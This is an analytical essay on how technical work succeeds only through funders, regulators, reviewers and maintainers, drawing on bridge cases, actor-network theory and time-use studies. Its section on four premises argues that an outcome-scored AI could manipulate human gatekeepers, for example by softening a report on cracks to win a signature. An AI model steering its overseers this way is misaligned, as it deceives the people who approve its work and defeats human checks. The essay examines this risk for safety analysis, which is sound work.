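# People and Institutions as Part of How Technical Work Succeeds, and What This Means for Capable AI

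## Technical success, technical correctness and the people in between

Engineering, programming and mathematics are technical fields in the sense that calculation, measurement or testing can settle much of what makes work in them good. But most technical work needs other people before it has any effect. For example, a city pays for a bridge, an engineer signs the drawings, and a maintainer accepts new code into a program. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have all studied how much these people decide. This also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that becomes very good at technical work might have to become good at predicting, and perhaps influencing, the people the work depends on.

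Suppose a city's engineers ask an AI system to get a new footbridge design built, with a 60-metre span over a major road. The system can work out the loads and size the members, but the funder, the checking engineer, the licensed signatory, the contractor, the safety regulator and the users can each stop the bridge from being built or used.

### From calculation to open bridge

The city funder comes first, because the bridge can't be built without money or a firm promise of it. British rules for major roads set out most of the remaining steps in writing. Under the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *CG 300* (2025), since replaced by a later version, the designer begins with an "approval in principle", a document that fixes the criteria and methods for the detailed design. A technical approval authority, the safety regulator in this example, has to agree to it and sign it. Besides safety,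 its officials consider appearance, environmental impact, lifetime cost and whether the designer has consulted the people with a stake in the bridge. If construction hasn't started within three years, the designer has to submit the document again.

The design then goes to a checking engineer. The footbridge spans more than 50 metres, which puts it in the strictest of four categories, so the check team must come from a separate organisation and the regulator must agree to the choice. The checkers build their own analytical models and may not swap calculation sheets with the designers, though the two teams may talk to ensure their results are comparable. A team leader and a senior representative of each organisation then sign certificates declaring that they have used due professional skill and care. (In the United States, a licensed engineer's seal serves a similar purpose.) The contractor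 cannot begin until the regulator accepts those certificates. Once the bridge is built, the contractor and an independent examiner certify that it matches the agreed design, and the bridge stays closed to the public until the regulator accepts that certificate or an interim one.

The regulator never checks the arithmetic. Calculations are not part of the submission, and if a designer sends them anyway, nobody at the authority reviews them. This division of labour dates from the early 1970s, when bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction. According to an earlier edition of the rules, the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2021), the Ministry of Transport responded by requiring a certificate of independent checking, while its own staff continued to examine design criteria and methods but not computations. The regulator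 therefore relies on other people to vouch for the arithmetic, and an AI system would still need those people even if its calculations were flawless.

### Correct, accepted, adopted

Technical work can be judged by three standards. It is correct, or technically correct, if it meets its specification, as a test, a measurement or a proof checker could show. It is accepted once a person with the power to refuse it approves it, and adopted once people use it and it does its job. "Technical success" means that people have accepted, built or adopted the work and that it does its job. Some footbridges have met some of these standards and failed others.

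People accepted a faulty design for a pedestrian bridge in Miami, though many of them could have objected. On 15 March 2018 the 174-foot span, still under construction, fell onto the road below and killed six people. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the collapse to errors that the design firm, FIGG, made in calculating loads and capacity. A second firm, Louis Berger, reviewed the design and missed the errors. FIGG had itself hired this "independent" reviewer, according to NSPE, an American society of professional engineers. Cracks then appeared in the structure, and the NTSB faulted five organisations, including the university that owned the bridge and the state transport department, for failing to stop work and close the road. On the day of the collapse, a crew was retensioning steel rods inside the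 bridge. According to Equipment World's *NTSB*, a trade-press account of the findings, this changed the design, so a professional engineer should have reviewed, signed and sealed it, but none did.

London's Millennium Bridge had the opposite problem. Roger Ridsdill Smith, one of its engineers, told the trade magazine Building that two teams at the engineering firm Arup had worked in isolation and reached the same figures, and that another firm, Mott MacDonald, had then examined the scheme independently. The design met and exceeded every applicable code, according to *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, but the codes did not cover the sideways swaying that occurred when the bridge opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, and it swayed so much that some had to hold on to the balustrades. It closed on 12 June.

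The cause was the walkers. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Ridsdill Smith and Tony Fitzpatrick report crowd tests showing that each pedestrian pushes sideways, on average, with a force proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck. The more the bridge moves, the harder people push it. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, put this in terms of damping, the tendency of a structure to lose the energy of its own vibration. If $c_0$ is the bridge's own damping and $\bar\sigma$ is the average amount that one walker contributes, then with $N$ walkers the total is

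$$c_T = c_0 + N\bar\sigma .$$

Since $\bar\sigma$ is usually negative, every extra walker reduces the damping. Past a critical number, $N_{\text{crit}} = -c_0/\bar\sigma$, the total damping drops below zero and the sway grows exponentially. Arup's engineers thought walkers triggered this by falling into step with the bridge. Belykh and colleagues argue that any falling into step is a result of the sway, and they list about 30 bridges with the same problem, some decades older than the Millennium Bridge. On either account, the design was correct by its specification, which left out how people walk on a moving floor. Arup added dampers sized for a crowd of two people per square metre.

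Construction of London's Garden Bridge never started, although the project secured planning permission in December 2014 and the trust behind it awarded a construction contract in February 2016. Transport for London (2019) put the final bill at almost £53.5 million, about £43 million of it public money, and the BBC's *Failed London Garden Bridge project cost £53m* gives the cost of the design alone as more than £9 million. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, records that the project ended after a new mayor, Sadiq Khan, declined to guarantee the cost of maintaining the bridge. Unresolved issues with land rights and planning permission had already made the funding less secure. Better structural calculations would not have helped, because none of these problems came from faults in them.

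Other technical work depends on people to different degrees. Computer-checked proofs depend on them least, because a program such as Lean checks each logical step, and no one's opinion affects whether the proof is valid. AI systems produced a series of such proofs in 2026. Mathematicians still decide whether the formal statement captures the question they meant to ask and whether the result is worth building on.

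A code change falls somewhere between the proof and the bridge, because automated tests check it and then a maintainer, one of the people who look after a shared program, decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the maintainers' decisions. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, so METR scaled its results to allow for this inconsistency. After that adjustment, the automated score was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'.

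Taste explains only part of that gap. Some rejections concerned style and project conventions, but others involved incorrect code that had passed the tests, either because it broke something elsewhere or because it failed to fix the problem. The AI systems also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, which can make the tests too strict for other valid solutions.

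When people write down what they want, they can also make some of their reasons for accepting work part of what counts as correct. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark designed to test whether a maintainer would merge the code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote, covering style and project conventions as well as behaviour. A grader can now check part of what used to be a maintainer's private judgement. A city could do some of this for a footbridge by publishing exactly what it will fund, but it would struggle to specify what a future mayor will want.

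### The terms, applied to the footbridge

A gate is a point where a person or institution can approve or reject the work, such as the regulator's decision on the certificates or the funder's decision on the money. A handoff is the point where an AI's output passes to a person who decides what happens next, as when the system sends its drawings to the checking engineer.

An outcome-steering planner is a system that chooses actions by the results it predicts they will have. If the AI system has drafted two covering letters for the regulator and sends the one it predicts will make the bridge more likely to be built, it is steering by outcome. A program that only computes member sizes is not, however good its engineering. To make predictions about the regulator, the system needs a human model, which is anything in the system that lets it predict what people believe, want or will do. A learned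 pattern that a certain city never funds steel decks would count, so a human model need not be a separate component or involve much psychology.

Influence here means any effect on a person's decision, from honest explanation to deceit. It includes a clear drawing that helps the checking engineer see why a joint is safe, and a report that leaves out cracks.

The last two terms describe how a planner can treat a handoff. A firebreak is a handoff beyond which the effects of the AI's choices no longer influence what it chooses. If the system aims only to produce drawings that satisfy the design code, what the engineer does with them afterwards doesn't affect how it draws them. A lever is a person's decision that a planner uses to reach its intended outcome. If the system aims to get the bridge opened, the engineer's signature is a step in its plan, so it has a reason to choose drawings, wording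 and timing that will get the signature. The engineer could receive the same drawings in both cases, so watching the handoff may not reveal whether it is a firebreak or a lever.

### The argument in four premises

These terms allow a compact statement of the worry about technical AI.

1. Success in most technical fields runs through people. The footbridge needs a yes at every gate, and then users who can cross it safely.
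2. Excelling at success therefore requires modelling those people. A system that cannot predict what the regulator will refuse will keep submitting designs that the regulator refuses.
3. A planner that models people, and whose score depends on success, will influence them when that pays. If a softer paragraph about cracking makes a signature likelier, the planner has a reason to write the softer paragraph.
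4. Handoffs to humans do not stop this. Giving the drawings to an engineer changes who acts next, but the system may have picked those drawings for what the engineer would do with them.

Working in a technical domain therefore does not confine a system to steering technical outcomes. A system that only ever works on bridges could still end up steering funders, engineers and regulators.

Someone could accept parts of this argument and reject the rest. It is about success, so it does not apply to a system scored only on correctness, such as one that earns credit only when Lean accepts its proof. "Requires" in premise 2 is a strong word, because a system might satisfy maintainers who have published a rubric with hardly any idea of who they are. Premise 3 applies only when influencing people helps, and describing sound work plainly may often be the easiest way to get approval. Any handoff that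 works as a firebreak is a counterexample to premise 4. These objections matter for AI risk because anyone who hopes to make a powerful AI safe just by keeping it to engineering or science, with people handling everything else, is relying on at least one of the four premises being false.

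## Winning allies as part of making science and technology work

Some sociologists of science have defended a version of the first premise since the 1980s. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law, who developed actor-network theory, argue that scientists and engineers succeed by recruiting and keeping allies, which can be things as well as people. On this view, the designer of a footbridge has to recruit a funder, a regulator, some steel and the ground under the foundations, and the project can fail if any one of them doesn't behave as planned. They call this recruiting "enrolment", meaning getting others to take up the roles a project depends on.

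### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The best-known case comes from *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), which followed three marine researchers who tried to restock St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, with scallops during the 1970s. Scallops had almost disappeared from nearby Brest, and the St Brieuc catch was falling too. In Japan, the researchers had seen scallop larvae attach themselves to collectors, netted bags hung in the sea. The larvae grew there, safe from predators, until growers sowed them on the sea bed. Nobody knew whether the French species would attach itself too.

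Callon divides what the researchers did into four "moments", which can overlap. The first, problematisation, is defining a problem so that other people need you to solve it. The researchers argued that the fishermen wanted a long-term income, that their scientific colleagues wanted knowledge, and that the scallops needed to survive. They said all of this depended on finding out whether the larvae anchor. This made their research programme what Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

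Interessement covers the steps that hold others in their assigned roles and cut them off from competing influences. The researchers used collectors to keep out starfish and protect the larvae from currents and dredges. They held meetings with the fishermen's representatives, where they presented graphs of the shrinking stock and reports of the Japanese results. For their colleagues, they gave conference talks and wrote papers stressing how little anyone knew about scallops.

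If interessement works, it leads to enrolment, in which the others take up their roles. Enrolling the larvae took the most effort. They anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and they developed more slowly on straw or broom, which kept water from flowing properly through the collector. The colleagues would accept the number of anchored larvae as sufficient if the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted the result. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

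In the last moment, mobilisation, a few members of each group come to represent the rest. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and the people at a conference represented the whole discipline. In November 1974 the three researchers presented their tables and curves at Brest, and from then on they could speak for all three groups.

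The alliance then broke down. The researchers put out their collectors again in the following years, but the collectors stayed empty, which they blamed on currents, water temperature, predators and disease. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first batch were growing in an area protected by a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them, ignoring what their representatives had agreed. The researchers' colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations paying for the experiment grew sceptical. When Callon's account ends, the researchers are redesigning the collectors and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

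The raid directly supports premise 1, because it would have wrecked the restocking even if the larvae had anchored every year. It also shows that the researchers knew little about the fishermen they relied on. They had assumed that the average fisherman understood his long-term interests, and they had negotiated only with delegates. The empty collectors were a different kind of failure, because persuading people could not have filled them. Callon describes both failures in the same language, writing that the scallops "become dissidents", because he follows a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires the observer to use one vocabulary for nature and society. He chose that vocabulary himself and grants that it is no more valid than any other.

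### Making other people want what you need

Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, focuses on how scientists and engineers win people over. A claim or a machine spreads only if other people take it up, but they may change it beyond recognition. Rudolf Diesel's engine worked reliably only after many other engineers had altered it, and some of his colleagues then denied that it was still his. An innovator therefore has to enrol people and also keep their behaviour predictable. Latour calls the solution "translation", which means reinterpreting people's interests so that they pursue them by way of the innovator's project. He describes five ways to do this.

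The easiest way to win allies is to offer people something they already want, but they then decide what becomes of it. In 1890 the bacteriologist Robert Koch alluded in a lecture to a possible vaccine against tuberculosis. His audience was so eager for one that they thought he had announced it, and patients travelled to Berlin for injections that disappointed them. It would suit innovators better if other people adopted their goal, but Latour thinks people rarely do, because they have no reason to unless the way to their own goal is blocked.

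A more promising way to win allies is to offer them a detour around an obstacle. Early in the twentieth century, navies built battleships with so much steel that their magnetic compasses stopped working properly. Elmer Sperry's group offered a gyrocompass, which doesn't depend on magnetism, but they hadn't finished inventing it, so the navy had to pay for the research first. According to Latour, sponsors will accept such a detour if their usual route is clearly closed and the detour is well signposted and looks short. If it drags on, they begin to feel cheated, as the engineering firm MAN did while it waited for Diesel's engine.

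The fourth way is to change people's goals, or even the groups they belong to. When American generals saw no need for an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard asked how they would win the war if Germany built one first. George Eastman found few buyers among serious photographers, so he set out to make everyone "from 6 to 96" want to take pictures. An innovator can also move people by steps too small to notice. Latour's example is a French columnist who, after the defeat of 1871, led readers from wanting revenge on Germany to wanting healthier soldiers, then better science, and finally to writing to their representatives about the research budget.

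An innovator who does all this well enough becomes indispensable, which is Latour's fifth translation. Eastman's company no longer has to persuade the public to buy cameras, because people who want photographs come to it on their own.

Latour ranks these methods by how much freedom they give the innovator, but they also differ a good deal in honesty. Sperry's sponsors could know they were paying for an unfinished instrument, whereas the gradual drift works because people don't notice how far they have moved.

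Latour also insists that winning people over is not enough. In his examples, persuasion brings in time and money, but the technology then has to work. Farmers were interested in Louis Pasteur's anthrax research because he promised a vaccine, and they would have lost interest if it had worked erratically. His collaborators found that success depended on the temperature of the culture. A few days at 44°C produced a usable vaccine, while 45°C killed the bacillus and 41°C made it useless. Eastman's customers would likewise have gone elsewhere if the coating on his film had kept blistering.

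### The laboratory head and the bench scientist

Some scientists would say that none of this describes their job. Latour answers them with a story about a California laboratory. One observer follows the head of the laboratory for a week, while another follows a colleague who stays behind and spends twelve hours a day testing pandorin, a newly found brain substance.

The head of the laboratory begins the week at the bench too, but soon phones a dozen other scientists, and then flies to Aberdeen to see a critic who denies that pandorin is a real, independent substance. The head discusses patents and clinical trials with a drug company in the south of France, and a new laboratory with the French health ministry. In Washington, the head joins representatives of diabetic patients at a meeting with the President and asks for more research money, then lobbies the National Academy of Sciences to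 create a new subsection. Back home, the head visits a slaughterhouse and tries to get the staff to cut sheep's heads differently, because their method damages the part of the brain the laboratory needs.

The colleague is a bit condescending about all this travel. "I am just doing science," she says. But by the end of the year she has published in a journal section the head created and hired a technician on a fellowship from the diabetics' association. Two graduate students have joined her after hearing the head lecture. She has a new instrument for mapping tiny amounts of such substances in the brain, from a company the head helped set up. The brain tissue also arrives in better condition.

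Latour concludes that she can concentrate on the bench because the head of the lab keeps going out to find support. The more specialised and expensive her work becomes, the more people the head has to convince. Latour contrasts her with João, a Brazilian chip designer who has no such support. The government and industry lose interest in chips made in Brazil, his equipment becomes obsolete, and his supervisor moves to Belgium. With no colleagues left to test his designs, João can no longer tell whether they are any good.

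These stories illustrate a claim more than they prove it. Latour says in his notes that the laboratory head is "an ideal-type and not a real example", though he says the details are accurate, and he calls João a collage. Still, the pattern is easy to recognise, and it shows that premise 1 can be true of a project without being true of everyone who works on it. The laboratory's success depended on ministers and slaughtermen, but its best bench scientist never had to think about them. Research organisations divide labour like this all the time, and an AI system might fill either role.

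### Heterogeneous engineering

In *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering*, Law gives the name "heterogeneous engineering" to the work of fitting people, skills, devices and natural forces into an arrangement that holds together even though some of them are unhelpful or hostile. One of his examples is Thomas Edison's electric lighting, which needed permission from politicians as well as a suitable filament. His main example is the sea route that the Portuguese opened to India.

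In 1291 the Vivaldi brothers left Genoa in two galleys to look for an ocean route to India, and no European saw them again. A galley needed 150 to 200 men to move it, so it could not go far without stopping for water. The Saharan coast had none, and beyond Cape Bojador the wind and current made it very hard to return by the same route. Better sailing ships, which needed no rowers, and the magnetic compass solved part of the problem. Portuguese sailors solved the rest by heading north-west on the way home, away from Africa and out into the Atlantic, until they reached winds that carried them back. They called this loop the *volta*.

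Sailing so far from land created another problem, because pilots could no longer use the coast to tell where they were. Astronomers knew how to work out latitude from the sun, but pilots did not. Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, describes how King John II set up a commission in 1484 to find a method. Its members included the royal physician and José Vizinho, who had been a pupil of a leading astronomer. They took an astrolabe, an instrument for measuring and calculating the positions of stars, and removed everything except the part that measures height above the horizon. They also supplied tables of the sun's declination $\delta$, which is its angular distance north or south of the equator on each date, and rules for using them. If the sun was north of the equator and the pilot's shadow fell to the north at midday, he measured its height $a$ and calculated his latitude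 as

$$\text{latitude} = 90^\circ - a + \delta .$$

A midsummer reading of 75°, with a declination of about 23.5°, gives 38.5° north, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. Other combinations of season and shadow needed other rules, and a pilot had eight to learn, plus a special case for a ship on the equator at an equinox.

The astronomy was already old, but the commission produced a version that a man with little education could use on a moving deck, and the Portuguese backed it up with formal training. Law still identifies the mariners as the least reliable part of the system, because the stars and instruments were dependable while many pilots remained inexpert. However correct the method was, it could help a ship only if the pilot had learned to use it.

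When Vasco da Gama reached Calicut in 1498, Muslim merchants who controlled the spice trade turned the ruler's court against him. Later Portuguese fleets brought more guns and bombarded the town. Law analyses the merchants and the Atlantic winds alike, as forces that the Portuguese had to overcome or use.

The same approach can explain a failure. Law and Callon used it to study the TSR-2, a British military aircraft, in a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992). The project started in the late 1950s and won support because it appealed to different groups for different reasons. The air force wanted a strike and reconnaissance aircraft, the Treasury wanted one cheap machine that could do everything, and the Ministry of Supply wanted a contract that would push a dozen aircraft makers into merging. The Navy opposed the project because it wanted the air force to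 buy the Navy's own smaller aircraft, the Buccaneer. Air force planners responded by asking for an aircraft so large and fast that the Buccaneer could not qualify.

Those bargains shaped the aircraft. It needed a small wing for supersonic flight but a large one for short take-off, so the designers chose a small wing with very large flaps and two extremely powerful engines. They unanimously wanted Rolls-Royce to build the engines, but the ministry gave the contract to Bristol Siddeley, apparently to further its policy of mergers. The manufacturer supposedly in charge of the project controlled only about 30% of the spending.

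In December 1962 one of the TSR-2's new engines blew up during a ground test and destroyed the aircraft carrying it. Engineers did not find the cause until the summer of 1964. The design team had removed a bearing that they feared would catch fire and had widened a shaft to compensate. In certain conditions, air around the shaft then vibrated at the shaft's natural frequency until the shaft broke apart. By that time the Labour Party was attacking the project in public and Australia had chosen an American rival. Official estimates of the total cost rose from at most £250 million in January 1959 to more than £600 million six years later, although the figures are not strictly comparable. The TSR-2 made a successful first flight eighteen days before the general election of October 1964. Labour won, and the new government cancelled the project in 1965.

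Politics and the engine both contributed to the TSR-2's failure. Delays eroded support for the project, and ministries caused some of those delays through decisions they had made for their own reasons. Unlike the Garden Bridge, the TSR-2 had serious technical faults, but it lost its backers even though it flew.

### Do facts need allies, or consist of them?

Actor-network theory has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, people have to take up a fact or a machine before it has any effect, so its makers need allies. On the strong reading, a fact consists of its alliances, and nothing else makes it a fact. Latour's first principle contains both. Few people would dispute its premise, that the fate of facts and machines depends on later users. From this Latour concludes that the qualities of those facts and machines are "a consequence, not a cause, of a collective action", which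 doesn't follow. Whether anyone uses a vaccine depends on doctors and patients, but the vaccine can still have worked before any of them heard of it. In a separate rule, Latour forbids historians to explain the end of a scientific dispute by pointing to nature, on the grounds that people agree on what nature is like only once the dispute is over.

Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, accepts the weak reading. He agrees that a fact's status depends on later users, and that someone has to explain why it stays stable as it passes between them. But he thinks Latour's account of who wins is circular. Latour says that the side with more and better-aligned allies wins, which explains nothing if the only way to identify the stronger alliance is to see who won. Schuster also objects that Latour's characters all seem to agree on which facts are hard and which sacrifices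 are too great. Real opponents bring different knowledge and interests to an argument, which a historian has to work out.

Schuster also offers counterexamples. By Latour's standards, the physiologist Claude Bernard was poor at building networks, yet his results survived because a community of physiologists already existed to judge and use them. Galileo lobbied hard at the Vatican, but the Church condemned Copernican astronomy in 1616 and later put him on trial. His books had much more success with young philosophers such as Descartes, whom he had not tried to recruit. Latour also cites the historian Marc Bloch on water mills, and imagines a prince who forces every household to give up its hand mill. Schuster replies that Bloch described centuries of local disputes over landlords' customary rights and mentioned no such prince.

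Bernard's and Galileo's work succeeded through other people, which fits premise 1 of the argument about AI, but neither man succeeded by managing those people. In a field with working institutions, the institutions can recruit many of the allies their members need.

Other critics objected to different parts of the theory. Olga Amsterdamska argued in *Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!* (1990) that if only the strength of an alliance matters, it makes no difference whether someone built it with evidence or by force. The guns at Calicut show why that is a problem. Steven Shapin worried in *Following Scientists Around* (1988) that if everything is connected to everything else, and interests are themselves a product of the network, historians have nothing left with which to explain why people acted as they did.

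In *Epistemological Chicken*, Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) asked how Callon could know what the scallops did. They argued that because he is not a marine biologist, he has to rely on the researchers, so a method meant to treat scientists' claims neutrally ends up giving authority back to them. Callon and Latour replied the same year, in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!*, that they wanted to trace how scientists draw the line between nature and society in each case, not to draw it themselves. Law had taken a similar position in his work on the Portuguese, where winds and currents appear only as the system's builders encountered them. He also thought that other metaphors might do as well as words such as "force" and "strength".

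The reply is a reasonable rule for historians studying an unfinished dispute, but it doesn't establish that facts are made of alliances. In 1974 the colleagues at Brest agreed that the larvae anchored, and the collectors still came up empty afterwards. A defender could answer that the larvae were allies too, and that they defected. But if "allies" includes everything that affects the result, then "success needs allies" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about people in particular.

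Premise 1 is about people in particular, and it needs only the weak reading. It requires that funders, pilots or fishermen can stop a piece of work from succeeding, whether or not the work is correct. The strong reading would undermine the argument, because it doesn't allow technical correctness and technical success to differ. London's Millennium Bridge met every applicable code but still swayed, and a proof that Lean accepts stays valid even if no mathematician ever reads it.

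### Two quantitative tests

Case studies can show that people sometimes decide the outcome, but not how often, and nobody can repeat the St Brieuc Bay case with different fishermen. Two pieces of research come closer to a controlled comparison.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used an algorithm that finds related articles to map each scientist's small subfields, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 20%. The number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%, and these papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many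 of these people had not been active in the subfield before.

The deaths did not change the underlying biology, so the difference comes from people. It is less clear how the stars had kept others out. Few of them had enough control over grants or journals to block rivals when they died, which suggests that outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders also entered less readily where the star's surviving collaborators were close-knit. The 8% effect is modest, and it concerns who works on a question, not which answers are true.

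The other test was of peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each aimed to accept 22.5% of papers. If both had picked at random, they would have disagreed about $2 \times 0.225 \times 0.775$, or 35%, of the time, so they did better than chance, but not by much. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) reported that when the conference repeated the test in 2021, the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

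The papers in each pair were identical, so for many of them the result depended on who happened to read them. That supports premise 1, but it doesn't show that authors could have changed the result by influencing anyone. An author who doesn't know which reviewers will get a paper can do little about their individual tastes. The reviewers' scores did carry some information. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence (2021) compared the scores of the 2014 submissions with their later citations. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but there was no correlation among accepted ones, so the reviewers had been reasonably good at spotting weak papers and poor at telling which of the others would matter.

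## How much technical work is persuasion and coordination

Surveys of working time estimate that workers in ordinary technical jobs spend between about an eighth and well over half of their week dealing with other people. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers chose to count.

### Engineers

*Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering Graduates* (Trevelyan and Tilli, 2008) estimated that new engineers spend about 60% of their working time interacting with other people. The study recruited 192 new engineering graduates of the University of Western Australia and surveyed them every few months. About six months into their first jobs, the graduates estimated how many hours a week they spent on each of 18 activities. Spoken interaction, such as informal conversations, meetings and phone calls, took about 32% of their time. Written interaction, from text messages to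 formal documents, took another 28%. Calculation and simulation took 9%, and design and coding took 6.5%.

These are rough figures. The graduates chose from bands such as 5 to 15 hours, which the researchers counted as 7, and their answers added up to an average of 55 hours a week when they were working about 49. "Interaction" is also a broad category that includes writing formal documents (11% of working time), reading and checking them (7%) and attending training (5%). Without these, its share falls to about 37%.

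In *Mind the Gaps*, Trevelyan (2010) argues that engineers interact so much because no one person can learn everything a project needs. His evidence includes more than 120 interviews with engineers in Australia, India, Pakistan and Brunei. One young mechanical engineer, working on an offshore oil and gas platform near India, mainly gathered drawings and wrote instructions for welding, painting and cabling so that a subcontractor could do the work. Much of this would count as interaction in the survey, although nearly everything she wrote was technical.

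Engineers usually have no authority over the people they depend on. Trevelyan (2008) uses the term "technical coordination" for influencing other people to do necessary work willingly and on schedule. An engineer might ask a colleague to look for data, chase a contractor for samples, or persuade a client to sign off a specification. Only the client's signature is a formal approval, but a colleague who never finds the data can also hold up the project. Many engineers don't think of this work as engineering. According to Trevelyan and Tilli, coordination was the most prominent aspect of the work in an earlier set of interviews, but none of the engineers mentioned it by name.

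Most coordination probably isn't persuasion in the everyday sense. In *The Communication Patterns of Engineers Within an SME in 2012*, Gopsill, McAlpine and Hicks (2013) asked engineers at a small British company that makes equipment for disabled people to sort their communications about design by purpose. Persuasion wasn't among the ten purposes listed, and the engineers didn't suggest any others, though they could have. The closest purpose was proposing a decision and asking for other engineers' input. Between 25% and 35% of the design communications were about solving problems with a product or process, and 12–18% were about ideas.

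The study collected only 30 responses, all from one firm. Someone who shares an idea may also want colleagues to adopt it. The ten purposes applied only to communications about design, and engineers may do more persuading with customers and suppliers. Still, if these engineers are at all typical, the 60% figure for interaction is too high an estimate for persuasion.

### Programmers

The largest studies of programmers' time come from Microsoft. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2021) draws on 5,971 responses, collected over four months, in which Microsoft developers described their previous workday. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that a typical developer spent about half the day on development and the other half on things like meetings and email. Developers spent an average of 96 minutes writing code on a good day and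 66 on a bad one.

A newer Microsoft survey gives a lower figure for communication. In mid-2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (*Time Warp*, 2025) asked developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. These percentages are too small for all 16 activities to add up to a full week, so they are probably medians, and they show the order of the activities better than their exact shares. Only 484 of the 6,000 developers invited completed the survey, which took place during a security drive at Microsoft.

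The share of the week that developers spend coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper about AI tools for software companies, compares the 11% figure with another survey, in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding because "coding" included debugging and improving existing code. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. That sample is tiny, but these developers already use AI.

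All of these figures rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. The blogger Dubach cites a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people's judgment of their own time may not have. Software can record some of that time directly. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2018) used it to monitor 20 developers at four companies for two weeks. Coding took about a quarter of their working time, and collaboration took about another quarter. The share for collaboration is well below the engineers' estimate of 60% but about twice the figure for meetings and communication in *Time Warp*.

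### Scientists

Much of the data on how scientists spend their time concerns funding. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, has surveyed thousands of lead researchers about their time on federally funded projects. In both 2005 and 2012, they reported spending 42% of it on meeting requirements rather than on active research. In 2018, the figure was 44% among 11,167 respondents. These are shares of the time spent on federally funded research, not of the whole working week. They also combine tasks that have to persuade a funder, such as grant proposals, with tasks that mostly have to comply with rules, such as progress reports and applications to use laboratory animals.

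In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to Australia's main funder of health research in March 2012. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days to prepare, and a resubmitted one took 28. At that rate, the 3,727 proposals in that round took roughly 550 years of work. About a fifth of the proposals in the survey won funding.

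Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get funding. The extra effort may still have helped, since people with weaker projects may have spent longer trying to improve them. But the result shows why the share of time spent on a task is a poor measure of its causal importance. A funder's decision can determine whether a project happens at all, even if another week of work on the proposal would not change that decision. A footbridge stays closed until a regulator signs its certificate, which might take only a minute.

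### Whole economies

Economists have tried to estimate how much of paid work is persuasion. In *One Quarter of GDP is Persuasion*, Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer (1995) judged how much of each occupation on the official American list consisted of changing other people's minds. They counted all of a lawyer's work as persuasion, for example, and smaller fractions of other jobs. Adding up the fractions gave them the quarter in their title. Gerry Antioch (2013) repeated the exercise with newer American data for the Australian Treasury's journal and got 30%.

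The total depends on the fractions, which are educated guesses. Lawyers, for example, also spend time reading case files, and an engineer's job could count as anywhere from 0% to 60% persuasion, depending on whether writing a specification qualifies. If both studies used similar weights, the growth from 25% to 30% is more informative than either figure alone, because it suggests that employment has shifted towards jobs that involve persuasion. It provides little evidence about how much persuasion technical jobs involve.

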